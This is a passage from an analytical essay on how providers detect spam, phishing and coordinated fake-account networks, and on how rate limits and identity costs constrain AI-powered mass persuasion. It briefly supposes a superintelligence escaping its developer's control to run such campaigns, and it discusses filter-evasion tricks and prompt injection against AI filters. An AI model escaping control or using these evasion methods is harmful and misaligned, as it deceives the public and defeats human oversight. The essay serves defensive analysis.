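Google's figures are also hard to reconcile. Google already claimed to block 99.9% of spam when ITPro reported on the company's early use of machine learning. Years later, Google said in *Email scams surge over the holiday* that a new language model blocked 20% more spam than before. A filter that already stops 99.9% of spam can't stop 20% more of the same spam. Google may have started counting more kinds of message as spam, or the two figures may cover different mail.

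Companies that sell email security to businesses publish competing claims. Microsoft (2026) reports that its Defender product missed 59% fewer serious threats than the nearest rival of one type between February and April 2026. Its competitor Proofpoint reports that, across 696 customer assessments, a median of 27.1% of the threats it blocked had got past Microsoft. Both claims could be true, because Proofpoint's figure covers only threats that Proofpoint caught and leaves out any that Microsoft caught and Proofpoint missed.

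Providers can also remove a message after delivering it. According to Microsoft figures reported by Portal ERP, Defender's catch rate for threats that had reached inboxes rose from 70.8% to 96% in one quarter. Removal helps more the sooner it happens. Proofpoint found that Microsoft took a median of 41.7 minutes to detect threats that Proofpoint had already blocked, long enough for many people to read an email and act on it.

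### Calls and texts

A phone company has less information to use, because a call has no content until someone answers. It has to decide whether to let the phone ring based on the number, the route the call took and the number's past activity, so the caller's persuasiveness can't affect that decision.

Caller authentication does for phone numbers roughly what DKIM does for email. In the United States, the company where a call starts can vouch for the caller's right to use the number by attaching a digital signature, which the receiving company checks. This system, STIR/SHAKEN, makes it harder to pose as someone else's number but, like DKIM, doesn't show what the caller intends to do.

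Detecting abusive texts depends more on registration. American carriers expect businesses that send automated texts from ordinary numbers to register who they are and what they plan to send, and can block traffic from those that don't. Carriers and phone software also block numbers with a bad history. Google's Phone app, for example, stops known spam calls before the phone rings, according to Google Cloud. This doesn't work against a number on its first day of use, because it has no history yet.

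A filter can check the words in a text, so better writing could help the text get past it. But on a messaging service with end-to-end encryption, only the sender's and recipient's devices can read the message. The company running the service can't inspect the wording in transit, so it has to rely on user reports and account behavior.

### Accounts that act together

Social media companies must also detect coordinated accounts, which pose as independent people but belong to one operator. Each account may look harmless on its own, so investigators look for unusual things that many accounts have in common, such as a device, a sequence of actions or a link that hardly anyone else shares. They can draw the accounts as points and connect any two that share something rare. Genuine users mostly have few such connections with strangers, while accounts run by one operator tend to form dense clusters.

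Renée DiResta, who has long studied influence operations, explains in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again* that platform companies can see technical clues such as IP addresses, login patterns, devices and links between accounts. Outsiders can't see these, but they can follow an operation from one platform to another.

Outsiders can uncover an influence operation in detail, as they did with a Russian one before the 2026 American midterms. *One Network, Three Ballots* (2026), a report by Alethea, a company that tracks online influence campaigns, attributes the operation to Doppelgänger, a Russian state-backed group known for cloning news websites. More than 50 fake personas on X posted in three waves between 7 and 9 October, in bursts timed to the second. More than 1,000 other accounts then spread their posts through unrelated conversations.

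Those 1,000 accounts added no words of their own, so a text classifier would have had no original text to classify. But every account Alethea sampled was created within the same 8.5 hours on 5 October. If unrelated accounts were created at random times over a year, only about one in 1,000 would fall in any given window of that length. Many real people also joined X that day, so the date alone is weak evidence, but it becomes strong evidence when the accounts all promote the same posts.

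Each of the accounts posted only about once every 14 minutes, which is normal for a busy user, but together they produced some 80 posts a minute. The operator had also registered two of the cloned news sites seven seconds apart. X suspended accounts within days, leaving only about 38,000 of an estimated 150,000 posts visible by 10 October. Even before they were removed, the posts had attracted little real engagement.

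Other investigations have used similar links. DFRLab's *Inauthentic X accounts targeted American and Canadian politicians amid student protests* (2024) connected accounts to the Israeli firm Stoic through the pages they followed, the websites they promoted and the date several of them stopped posting. The Citizen Lab's *BlackCore's Influence Operations for Hire* (2026) started from another Israeli company's digital infrastructure and found that the company had trained government employees in Angola and supervised an influence operation there.

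Investigators have often used clues from the writing as well. In 2023, Meta linked clusters of Chinese propaganda accounts partly by their misspellings and clumsy translations, and partly by how and when they posted (WQCS, 2023). In a later Chinese campaign, Alethea found phrases that read like literal translations from Mandarin. All 348 posts also fell within Beijing working hours, 99.4% of them from Monday to Friday, with a dip at lunchtime. Writing the posts with a good language model would correct the translations but would not by itself change the posting times.

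Detecting false accounts by their shared behaviour produces false positives. Fans, activists and employees of the same company often share the same link at the same time, and hundreds of students may use one university network. Shared behaviour shows that accounts are connected, but not that the people behind them are fake. On a platform with 300 million genuine users, a test with a 0.1% false positive rate would wrongly flag 300,000 people.

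### Groups of AI-run personas

Copied wording has exposed many older networks of false accounts, whose operators reused text because writing it took time. An AI can give each account its own biography, interests and style, and maintain all of them for months, so copied wording would stop being a useful clue.

Operators have begun to use AI in this way. OpenAI's *“Data Center Bandwagon” Campaign* (June 2026) described a group of accounts, probably from China, that had ChatGPT write posts criticising American data centres. The accounts published them on several platforms, posing as Americans from various backgrounds. OpenAI's *“Tech and Tariffs” Campaign* (2026) described a second group that used ChatGPT to write short comments and make cartoons about American tariffs and technology policy, and to edit its members' work reports.

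On a social platform, two fake accounts that share an opinion, one posing as a retired teacher and the other as a young engineer, look like two people. OpenAI can see that one customer asked in Chinese for both accounts' posts to be written in English, but other platforms can't act on that information until OpenAI shares it.

Operators often spread AI-generated content by old, crude methods. Graphika's *PuppetMaster* identified 68 likely fake accounts and channels, 47 of them on YouTube, that all shared the same AI-generated video on 14 and 15 April 2026.

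A more capable AI could vary its accounts' behaviour as well as their words. But accounts that promote the same message must eventually do something in common. Doing it less often makes the accounts harder to connect, but also less useful to the operator.

### The chip-export accounts

The network that argued for letting Nvidia sell advanced chips to China shows both sides of this trade-off. Model Republic's *Hundreds of fake accounts defended Jensen Huang and attacked lawmakers*, the Midas Project's report of 10 November 2026 on its discovery of the network, describes more than 400 apparent sockpuppets (false accounts that pose as ordinary people) on X, Bluesky and Reddit. Their stated identities included day traders, a nurse's aide, a data scientist and a pencil-sketch artist. The network seems to have worked for various clients over several years, and it also supported the Rapid Support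 Forces, one side in Sudan's civil war.

From November 2025 the accounts posted thousands of times about Nvidia. They mostly defended the company and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, and attacked export controls, the rules on which chips American companies may sell to China. Model Republic traces the network to an Israeli influence operation that claims to have gone out of business. Nvidia's spokesperson told the Midas Project that the company had only recently learned of the accounts and had tried to identify who was behind them, so far without success.

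Parts of the campaign were carelessly run. After an unfavourable news story about Huang, six accounts defended Nvidia in nearly the same words. Another account sent a congresswoman the same reply three times in eight minutes. X listed about 80% of the accounts as American, but for nearly all of those it warned that the location might be wrong, which suggests they connected through a service that hides users' locations.

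Despite these mistakes, the network kept posting about Nvidia for a year before the Midas Project exposed it, while most of the Doppelgänger posts vanished within days. One likely reason is its low volume. Even if the 400 accounts wrote 10,000 posts about Nvidia in that year, each would have averaged only about two a month, too few to stand out. That volume is also far too low to reach a large part of the public, especially if few people follow the accounts.

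The operator may have had a smaller audience in mind. Dozens of the accounts replied more than 100 times to Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official who campaigns for export controls. Others insulted senators and members of the House committees that deal with China. Insults from strangers change few people's minds, but a politician who receives a hundred of them might conclude that voters dislike the policy. Misrepresenting public opinion in this way takes little skill in argument. There is no evidence that it worked in this case.

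A platform has even less to detect when the accounts are genuine. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* reported that someone had probably paid more than 80 influencers on X to promote articles favourable to the AI industry, mostly without disclosing any payment. The accounts belonged to the people they claimed to represent and had real followers and normal histories.

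### Counting what nobody found

In August 2026 X announced that it had found 200,000 suspected Chinese fake accounts. *X reveals foreign adversary behind fake accounts disseminating anti-data center messaging* (Nitzberg, 2026) reports that 200 of them had posted about American AI and energy policy. TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm* points out that X didn't say how many people saw the posts or what the other accounts were doing. DiResta warns that a platform's technical data may show that a network operates from China without showing who runs it or whether it has achieved anything.

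The number of accounts removed also doesn't show how many remain. If X had found 99% of such accounts, about 2,000 would be left, but if it had found only 10%, 1.8 million would be left. A rise in removals from one year to the next could mean that detection has improved or that operators are creating more accounts.

Google's advertising figures have the same gap. According to heise online's *Google blocked over 8 billion ads with AI assistance in 2025*, the company blocked about 25 million advertiser accounts that year, using signals such as account age and behaviour, and claims to stop over 99% of adverts that break its rules before anyone sees them. That percentage would leave out any advert that nobody recognised as a violation.

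One way to estimate the missing accounts comes from biologists, who use it to count fish. Two teams search independently, then compare their lists:

estimated total = (number found by team A × number found by team B) ÷ number found by both

Suppose a platform finds 1,000 fake accounts and outside researchers find 200, of which 100 are also on the platform's list. The platform found half of the researchers' accounts, so it has probably found about half of all fake accounts, which puts the total at about 2,000. The estimate depends on every account being equally easy to find. If both teams tend to catch careless operators and miss careful ones, their lists will overlap too much and the estimate will be too low, possibly by a lot if a very capable AI is running the accounts.

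A more reliable test starts with a known number of fake accounts. The Zurich experiment on Reddit accidentally provided such a test, and the spam filters caught 62% of its 34 accounts. The sample was small and came from one platform, and the academics running the accounts were not trying especially hard to avoid detection. A platform could repeat the test while protecting its users' interests by having an outside team run harmless accounts without telling the staff who look for fakes, then publishing the share that went undetected.

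## How rate limits work, and why they depend on the cost of an identity

A rate limit applies to every sender, whatever they write, so it doesn't have to tell abusive senders from honest ones as a spam filter does.

Engineers often build rate limits with an algorithm called the token bucket. Each account has an imaginary bucket that holds up to *b* tokens and gains *r* tokens per second until it is full. Sending a message spends one token, and a sender whose bucket is empty has to wait. In any period of *t* seconds, the sender can spend the tokens already in the bucket, at most *b*, and those that arrive during the period, at most *rt*. So

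most messages possible in time *t* = *b* + *rt*

The refill rate *r* limits how many messages an account can send in the long run, and the bucket's size *b* limits how many it can send at once. With a bucket of 10 tokens that gains 40 a day, a sender can write to ten people immediately but to no more than 50 in any 24 hours. With a bucket of 50 that gains 50 a day, the sender could send 50 messages in the morning and another 50 as new tokens arrived, for a total of 100 in a day. A counter that allows 50 messages a day and resets at midnight has a similar flaw, because an account can send 50 just before midnight and 50 just after.

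Unless an AI breaks into the provider's computers, it can send more only by earning a higher limit or getting another account.

### What real services allow

The table gives current limits from Google's and X's help pages, Microsoft's *Sending limits in Outlook.com*, and Meta's *Messaging Limits*, which covers businesses that use WhatsApp. Google and Meta apply their limits over a rolling 24 hours, so a sender can't use one day's quota just before midnight and the next day's just after.

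| Service | Daily limit | Lower limit for new or free accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Gmail for organisations | 2,000 emails, to at most 2,000 different outsiders | 500 emails on a free trial |
| Outlook.com, for Microsoft 365 subscribers | 5,000 recipients, including 1,000 the sender has never emailed | Lower, but Microsoft gives no figure |
| WhatsApp for businesses | From 2,000 people to no limit | 250 people |
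| X | 500 direct messages | 50 posts and 200 replies for accounts that don't pay |

An ordinary personal Gmail account can send about 500 emails a day, according to Google.

Outlook's separate limit on new recipients is well suited to stopping mass campaigns, because most honest people write mainly to people they already know. WhatsApp's limit similarly doesn't count messages a business sends within a "customer service window", when it is replying to someone who contacted it.

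New accounts have to earn higher limits. Google's service for organisations raises limits only after the customer has paid at least $100, and the increase can take up to another 75 days. A business on WhatsApp can raise its limit from 250 people a day to 2,000 by verifying its identity, or by sending 2,000 messages in 30 days from templates that Meta rates as high quality. After that, Meta raises the limit automatically, one level at a time, if message quality stays good and the business has used at least half of its current allowance in the past week.

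An AI that writes messages people like can therefore get its limits raised, though it can't exceed them. It might get its WhatsApp limit removed. Waiting periods are harder to shorten this way, but an operator can open thousands of accounts at once and wait for them all to age.

American phone companies also charge for business texts. Vonage, which sends texts for other companies, lists a fee of 0.45 cents per text to T-Mobile customers and 0.4 cents to Verizon customers. At the higher rate, texting 100 million people would cost $450,000 before Vonage's own charges. A sender can get around a cap per account by opening more accounts, but that wouldn't reduce a fee per text.

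### Sixty-seven thousand accounts

Suppose an operator wants to contact 100 million people in 30 days, and each account contacts 50 new people a day. One account reaches 1,500 people in that time, so the operator needs about 67,000 accounts.

Most of the limits in the table allow far more than 50 contacts a day. At Outlook's limit of 1,000 new recipients a day, 3,333 accounts would be enough. An operator would stay at 50 mainly to avoid detection, so the fear of losing an account may restrain a campaign more than the official cap does.

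In a Sybil attack, someone gets around a per-identity limit by creating many false identities. The computer scientist John Douceur argued in 2002 that a system can't realistically rule this out unless a trusted authority vouches for each identity. A cap of 50 messages per account limits the total only if accounts are scarce, because an attacker who can always create more accounts can keep sending messages.

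Accounts are plentiful at present. Most online platforms ask new users to enter a code sent by text, so a fake account needs a working phone number. In *Mapping the online manipulation economy*, Dek, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2025) studied the companies that sell these verifications and built the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, which tracks the daily price of a text verification for more than 500 platforms in 197 countries. The sellers run "SIM farms", banks of thousands of SIM cards that receive the codes.

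Over the year to July 2025, the average price of a verification was $0.08 for Facebook's owner Meta and $0.10 for X, but $1.02 for WhatsApp, according to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*. At these prices, the first verifications for 67,000 accounts would cost about $5,300 on Facebook, $6,700 on X and $68,000 on WhatsApp. The vendors keep millions of verifications in stock for the United States and Britain, so a buyer could probably get that many.

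The actual cost would be higher, because the operator also has to pay for internet connections that hide where the accounts come from, and some of the purchased verifications fail. When the Cambridge team tried to verify American Facebook accounts, one large vendor's numbers worked 21% of the time and another's more than 90%. At 21%, the operator has to buy nearly five verifications for each working account. Much of the difference comes from the kind of SIM. Virtual numbers are cheap, but platforms can often recognise and block them, while a physical SIM looks like any other customer's.

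### What early removal does to the bill

The calculation so far assumes that every account survives for the full 30 days. In general,

cost = people to contact × price of a working account ÷ (contacts per day × days before removal)

If providers close accounts after one day, each account reaches 50 people instead of 1,500, and the operator needs 30 times as many.

| When the provider removes an account | Accounts needed to contact 100 million people | Cost at $0.10 each | Cost at $1.02 each |
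|---|---|---|---|
| After 30 days | 67,000 | $6,700 | $68,000 |
| After 5 days | 400,000 | $40,000 | $408,000 |
| After 1 day | 2 million | $200,000 | $2 million |
| After 5 messages | 20 million | $2 million | $20 million |

By comparison, each persuaded voter cost $74 when researchers recruited a chatbot's audience with advertisements. If half of the 100 million messages arrived, 0.9% of recipients engaged (the rate for the ad that offered a dollar), and 5% of those changed their minds, the campaign would win about 22,500 supporters.

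At X's price, the accounts would cost 30 cents per supporter if they lasted 30 days, $9 if they lasted one day, and $89 if they lasted five messages. The AI's side of the conversations would add about $1. So false accounts are much cheaper than honest advertising unless providers remove them almost immediately. At WhatsApp's price, removing accounts after a day is enough to make advertising cheaper, because the accounts alone would cost about $91 per supporter.

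This comparison probably makes the false accounts look better than they are, since strangers who aren't paid a dollar are less likely to reply. The larger purchases would also push prices up. In the 30 days before national elections, the cost of a verification rose by an average of 15% on WhatsApp and 12% on Telegram, which the Cambridge team attributes to demand from influence operations. An operator who wanted 20 million accounts would presumably raise prices much more.

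Fraudsters can afford to pay more for accounts than political campaigns can. If each account cost $1.02 and lasted a day, an operator would pay about $2,000 per 100,000 people contacted, and the average loss from one victim would cover that ten times over.

### More contacts than people

Contacting 100 million people is a much smaller task than getting 100 million people to engage. If half of the messages arrive and 2% of the recipients engage, each message sent has a 1% chance of engaging someone. The operator would need to send 10 billion messages to engage 100 million people, and only a little over 8 billion people are alive.

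The operator could still afford enough accounts for 10 billion contacts. At 1,500 contacts per account, it would need 6.7 million accounts, which would cost about $670,000 at X's price. So the supply of people and their attention would limit the campaign before the cap or the cost of accounts did.

Writing to the same people again would help only a little if those who ignored the first message tended to ignore the second. Raising the share who engage would help much more. If 20% engaged instead of 2%, the campaign would need 1 billion contacts and 670,000 accounts, which is physically possible and would cost $67,000. Today's caps would therefore not greatly hinder a persuader that could reach that rate, as long as its accounts weren't shut down.

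### Making identities cost more

The price of a fake account depends partly on the law. Verifying an account cost an average of $4.93 in Japan and $3.24 in Australia, where SIM cards are more expensive and buyers must show photo identification. The average was $0.26 in the United States and $0.10 in Britain. In April 2025 Britain became the first country in Europe to pass a law against SIM farms.

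Strict rules in one country help only where users can see a number's origin. A WhatsApp user can see that a message comes from a foreign number, so an operator who wants to pass as Japanese needs a Japanese SIM. On Facebook, most readers won't notice that an account discussing American elections was registered in Russia, so an operator can buy verification wherever it is cheapest.

Photo identification also lets a phone company connect every number to a name. That matters to people who use a phone to organise against their government or hide from a violent partner, and to those who have no papers. Stronger document checks involve the same trade-off, but make a fake identity more expensive. *Web fraud enters a new age* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that criminals can buy complete synthetic identities from $200, and that these are said to pass banks' checks on new customers. At that price, 67,000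 identities would cost $13 million, and 2 million would cost $400 million. The sellers have a reason to exaggerate how well the identities work, but one good identity might also open accounts on many services.

A service can instead charge for each account. According to Hypebeast's *X Just Capped Free Accounts at 50 Daily Posts and 200 Replies*, X now limits free accounts to 50 posts a day, down from 2,400, and a subscription starting at $3 a month lifts the limit. Subscriptions for 67,000 accounts would cost $200,000 for a month, 30 times as much as verifying their phone numbers. But each account could then post more, so the operator might need fewer of them. The fee is trivial for a company but significant for a student in a poor country, and paying by card gives up anonymity.

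Proof of work requires the sender to spend computing time instead of money. Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed it for email in 1992. Before sending a message, the sender's computer has to solve a puzzle that takes a few seconds, while the recipient's computer can check the answer almost instantly. The puzzle depends on the message, the recipient and the date, so the sender can't reuse an old solution. Someone who sends 20 emails a day would hardly notice the delay, but a spammer who sends a million would need a great deal of computing power.

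Ben Laurie and Richard Clayton objected in 2004 that spammers often use hijacked computers and pay nothing for the computation. They estimated how hard the puzzles would have to be to stop spam, and concluded that puzzles that hard would also stop many legitimate senders.

If a computer must spend ten seconds solving a puzzle for each message it sends, one processor can send at most 8,640 messages a day. A network of 100,000 hijacked computers could still send 864 million a day, while a hospital with one processor would need nearly six days to write to 50,000 patients. Dwork and Naor foresaw the difficulty for legitimate bulk mail and suggested that an authority could hold a secret shortcut to the puzzles and sell its use, but someone would then have to decide who may buy it.

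Proof of work looks even less promising against a well-funded AI operator. Solving a ten-second puzzle for each of 100 million messages takes about 278,000 hours of processor time, which would cost around $11,000 at four cents an hour. Proof of work doesn't identify anyone, which is good for privacy, but it favours whoever has the most computers.

Personhood credentials, which Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig and colleagues set out in a 2024 paper, aim to give each person only one identity. A trusted issuer, such as a government, checks that an applicant is a real person who doesn't already have one of its credentials. The person can then prove to a website that they hold a credential without revealing who they are. The credential can produce a different pseudonym for each website, but always the same one on the same site. The site's owner can therefore recognise someone who registers twice or returns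 after a ban, but two companies can't combine their records to follow one user across both sites.

Personhood credentials would make removed accounts harder to replace. At present, an operator who loses an account on X can replace its phone verification for ten cents. With personhood credentials, the operator would have to find another person willing to sell or lend one. If accounts lasted a day, contacting 100 million people would take 2 million sellers or lenders, who would cost $40 million even at $20 each. Like money mules, they could go to the police, though a persuasive AI might also trick people into handing over their credentials. A credential also doesn't stop its owner from letting an AI write every message.

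Requiring credentials could do a lot of social harm. Hundreds of millions of people have no official identity documents, so they couldn't get a credential that depends on them. An issuer could scan irises instead, as the company behind the World project does, but many people don't want to give a company a scan of their eyes. If an issuer refused or cancelled someone's credential, that person could lose access to many services at once. If several issuers don't compare records, one person can also collect a credential from each.

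Some limits work without identifying the attacker because they count what each target receives. If a bank locks an account after ten wrong guesses at its four-digit code, the attacker has one chance in 1,000 of getting in, however many computers make the guesses. A messaging service could let each user receive only five messages a day from strangers. A million false accounts couldn't exceed that limit, but they could use up everyone's allowance and so block messages from honest strangers.

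### A cap on scientific papers

arXiv, a free online archive where researchers post papers before journals have reviewed them, recently introduced a cap per identity. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, announced that from 1 October 2026 each person could submit at most two papers a month. Before AI, the announcement explained, there was a practical limit to how fast anyone could write papers, and volunteer moderators dealt with the few people who were well above it. Submissions had since doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September 2026, and that month's papers generated almost 9,000 support requests. Boboris called the cap a "stopgap" while arXiv improves its methods of moderation.

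In October submissions rose to a record 42,152, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That was 4.4% more than in September. October has an extra day, so the daily average rose by only about 1%, though both months had 22 weekdays. If submissions double in two years, they grow by nearly 3% a month, which alone would have brought October's total to about 41,500.

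The cap applies to the person who submits a paper, not to all its authors. telescoper (2026), a blogger who writes about cosmology and academic publishing, predicted that large collaborations would get round it by having different co-authors submit. Five colleagues can submit ten papers a month between them, which gets round the cap as a Sybil attack would, but with real people and no deception.

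False identities are probably a minor factor, since arXiv had already made new accounts harder to get. Gault (2026) reports that since January new authors have needed an endorsement from an established author; before that, an academic email address was enough. In May arXiv also announced one-year bans for researchers who submit careless AI-written papers.

A simpler explanation is that most submitters were never near the limit. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, told Gault that a relatively small proportion of authors were sending many low-quality papers. Suppose 300 people had each sent ten papers in September. A limit of two each would have removed 2,400 papers, about 6% of the total. If a few thousand more people then submitted one paper each, perhaps because AI helped them finish it, the total would rise even though everyone obeyed the limit.

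The October figure shows that a cap per identity doesn't cap the total when more people can join or do more within their allowance. It doesn't show that the cap had no effect, because nobody knows how many papers would have arrived without it, and one month is too short to separate its effect from normal variation over the academic year. The number of submissions also doesn't measure the moderator time taken up by a few people, which arXiv most wanted to reduce. Better measures of the cap's effect would be the number of papers from the heaviest submitters, the share that moderators reject and the time an honest author waits.

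The cap also affects honest people who write a lot. Avasthi (2026), a critic of the policy, points out that rejected submissions count towards the limit. That discourages people from submitting junk, but it also means a moderator's mistake uses up half of a researcher's monthly allowance. Avasthi's larger complaint is that volunteers' available time now determines how much science enters the record each month, at a time when AI tools let some researchers produce in days results that used to take months. A looser cap would affect fewer of these people, but it would also let careless authors submit more.

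## Can the defenders keep up with a smarter attacker?

In the 2021 discussion under the essay *against intelligence*, the essayist predicted during a dispute over mass phone calls that "by the time a superintelligence exists you'd have equally matched spam detection", but gave no supporting argument. The prediction would come true only if defenders got AI about as strong as the attacker's in time, used it in most of the places where people receive messages, and benefited from it as much as the attacker did.

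History so far supports the essayist. Spammers have adapted to filters for more than twenty years, and email is still usable. But both sides had much the same technology throughout, so this is weak evidence about a contest in which one side has far better AI.

### Who has the strongest AI

Today's criminals probably have slightly weaker AI than defenders do. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, puts OpenAI, Anthropic and Google roughly level. The best Chinese models, which are also the best that anyone can download and run privately, have usually been six months to a year behind, though some recent ones compete on some tasks. A fraudster who wants an AI with no safeguards and no company watching therefore has to use a somewhat weaker one, while Google can defend Gmail with its best model.

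A superintelligence could reverse this. The leading laboratories already have stronger models than they have released, so a new system starts out ahead of anything that banks and phone companies can buy. If it escaped its developer's control, or the developer misused it, most defenders would be working with an earlier generation of models. Even a six-month lead would give an attacker time to run the 30-day campaign in the earlier example, which contacts 100 million people, six times before the defenders caught up.

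Google could use an unreleased model in its own email filters, but it would have to trust that model with its users' mail. One of the main reasons to worry about superintelligence is that nobody knows how to make one trustworthy, so a defender as intelligent as the attacker might have the same faults.

Using AI as a filter also gives attackers a new target. Rescorla warns that an AI system's behaviour becomes untrustworthy whenever it takes in text from outsiders, because the text may be designed to make it misbehave. AI spam filters are exposed to this risk because they constantly process hostile text.

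Using strong AI everywhere would also be expensive. Suppose a powerful model could screen an email for a tenth of a cent. Screening the 10 million spam emails that Gmail blocks each minute would cost $10,000 a minute, or over $5 billion a year. An attacker who spent the same amount on each of 100 million messages would pay $100,000. Providers can save the expensive model for messages that cheaper checks flag as doubtful, but a clever attacker would try to write messages that those checks would not flag.

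Changes that need many organisations to agree take longer still. The current version of DMARC, the email authentication standard, took about seven years.

### A game that never settles

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004), a paper from the University of Washington, models a simple version of this contest as a game between a spammer and a spam filter. The spammer gains when a message gets through but loses something with every change to it, since a message that changes too much no longer sells the product. The filter gains from correct decisions and loses from mistakes, and blocking a good message counts as a loss 10 to 1,000 times as large as missing a spam.

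Like the filter described earlier, theirs combined the odds from separate clues. In the earlier example, two clues raised the odds that a message was malicious to 606 to 1, and the filter blocked any message more than 95% likely to be malicious, or 19 to 1. Suppose the spammer adds innocent words that are each three times as common in good mail as in malicious mail. Each word divides the odds by three, so four of them lower the odds to about 7.5 to 1, or 88%, and the filter delivers the message.

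Dalvi and colleagues tested such tricks on 481 spam messages and 2,412 legitimate ones from a linguistics mailing list. The spammer could add up to 20 words to a message or replace up to 20 with synonyms. The team then adapted the filter to account for these changes. When a message looked innocent, the adapted filter identified the spam messages that a spammer could have disguised to look like it, and counted their probability as evidence of spam.

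| What the spammer does | Spam missed by the ordinary filter | Spam missed by the adapted filter |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94 of 481 | not tested |
| Adds innocent words | 481 | 93 |
| Replaces words with synonyms | 408 | 164 |

Adding words made the ordinary filter useless, but adapting the filter to this trick fully restored its performance. Adapting it to synonyms worked less well. The adapted filter blocked at most one good message in either case.

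When the team let both sides keep adapting, the game never reached a stable point. The innocent words that the spammer added became common in spam, so the filter began treating them as suspicious. Once the spammer dropped them, they began to look innocent again, and the spammer went back to using them. The filter's performance swung between two levels, but in every round the adapted filter did much better than the ordinary one.

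Attackers still use the trick. In July 2026 more than a million phishing emails padded with harmless text, some of it AI-generated, got past AI-based security tools, according to the OECD's *Over One Million Phishing Emails Evade AI Security via Text Salting* (2026). That is a small number for email, since Gmail blocks about a million spam messages every six seconds, but it shows that an old trick can still work against defences that use much newer technology.

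The 2004 experiment assumed that the spammer knew exactly how the filter worked, which is unrealistic. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek dropped that assumption and showed that an attacker can efficiently learn enough about a simple filter to get round it. The experiment also assumed that the filter's designers knew which changes the spammer could make and what each one cost, which is why the adapted filter did well. This assumption is harder to remove. A superintelligence could rewrite the whole message or do something no designer had thought of.

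### What a smarter filter still can't know

A filter can also fail because a message lacks the evidence the filter needs, and making the filter smarter won't fix that. In Litvak's tests of AI email agents, which decide by themselves whether to open a link, the most successful instructions told the agent to check whether the sender's domain matched the link. Ordinary phishing emails often fail this check, but an attacker can pass it by registering a new domain and using it for both the address and the link. With emails like these, the share that the same instructions caught fell by as much as half.

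The AI models had followed their instructions. Of their detailed explanations for letting one of these emails through, 98% were consistent with treating the matching domains as a sign of safety. Narrow instructions reduced the share of phishing that some capable models caught by up to 19 percentage points, apparently because the models stopped using other clues.

Litvak also tried instructions that accounted for the new trick. They recovered some of the lost performance, but letting a model override the matching-domain rule raised the share of good mail it blocked by 2.6 to 65 percentage points, depending on the model.

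The defenders' greatest advantage is probably that they own the channel and see the traffic to all their users, while an attacker sees mostly the results of its own attempts. If a forged email looks exactly like a genuine one, no reader can tell them apart, however intelligent, but the provider can still catch the forgery if it knows that the domain is two days old and has just been used to email 40,000 strangers. Defenders can also charge for access and change the rules whenever they like, as X did when it cut the limit for free accounts.

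Attackers have an advantage because they can choose the day, the victim and the least protected channel, and rehearse in private against any filter they can buy. They can fail a thousand times if one success makes up for the failures. Providers, unlike attackers, also have to deal with the consequences of false positives.

### Training people and collecting their reports

If filters miss a phishing message, the recipient has to spot it, and many employers train staff to do so. Litvak cites a controlled study from 2025 in which Rozema and Davis gave 12,511 employees lecture-based training, interactive training or no training. Neither kind of training produced a statistically significant fall in clicks on phishing links. Every effect they measured was tiny, and if training had no effect, chance alone would produce differences at least as large as theirs about 45% of the time.

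For *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun sent simulated phishing emails to more than 14,000 employees of one company over 15 months. Training built into these exercises didn't make people more resistant, and it sometimes made them more likely to fall for the next email. But when the company pooled employees' reports of suspicious emails, it could detect new campaigns quickly with a manageable amount of extra work, and employees kept reporting over long periods.

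Pooling reports of phishing emails works because one alert recipient can protect everyone else. Suppose each recipient has a 1% chance of reporting a phishing email. If an attacker sends it to 1,000 people, the chance that nobody reports it is about one in 23,000. If the attacker sends it to ten people, the chance is 90%. An AI that wrote more convincing emails might lower the reporting rate to 0.1%, and then even an email sent to 1,000 people would have a 37% chance of going unreported. Pooled reports therefore protect well against mass campaigns by today's attackers but poorly against a few well-chosen emails.

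### Which side gains as both grow

Even if both sides get equally powerful AI, the balance between them can shift. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, found that when attackers and defenders both invest more, the growth can help the attacker at first and the defender later.

One of their models concerns software flaws. A program has *N* flaws, and each side finds some of them at random. The defender fixes whatever it finds, so the attacker can use only the flaws that the defender missed:

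usable flaws = flaws the attacker finds × share of flaws the defender missed

With ten flaws, the expected results are:

| Flaws the defender finds | Usable flaws if the attacker finds as many | Usable flaws if the attacker puts in twice the effort |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 | 3.2 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 5 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 2 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |

When both sides search only a little, they mostly find different flaws, so more searching by both gives the attacker more to use. With enough searching, the defender finds all ten flaws, and even an attacker with twice the resources has none left to use.

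The defender also benefits when the attacker uses the same AI. If a criminal and a software company both use it to look for flaws in the company's software, they will tend to find the same ones, and the company can fix them. Similarly, an email provider could have a commercial model write phishing emails and train its filter on them. An attacker with a different and better AI would be harder to anticipate.

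Rescorla thinks that AI currently favours attackers in cybersecurity and may continue to do so for some time, which would fit the early part of this pattern. It is less clear whether the later part would ever arrive for persuasion. Garfinkel and Dafoe left phishing to future work. Their pattern appears when full coverage of a route closes it and the defender can eventually cover every route. A passkey comes close to closing a route, but a text filter doesn't, because a filter strict enough to catch everything would also block a lot of good mail. There are also a great many routes to a person, and new ones appear all the time.

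Mass email may be more like missile defence, another of their cases. Suppose a ship fires two interceptors at each incoming missile, and each interceptor has a 90% chance of hitting. Out of 100 missiles, one gets through on average. If both sides have ten times as many weapons, ten get through. So when both sides grow in proportion, the attacker benefits.

If a filter catches a fixed share of spam, ten times as much spam means ten times as much gets delivered. More checks on each message would help, but only if a message that gets past one check doesn't also get past the next. Rate limits instead reduce the number of attempts.

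The model of software flaws also assumes that both sides can find every flaw. If there are five more flaws that only the attacker's AI can find, however long the defender's AI searches, the attacker will always have those five left. A far more intelligent attacker might have this advantage, and the defender couldn't remove it by spending more.

### Defending the channel or the model

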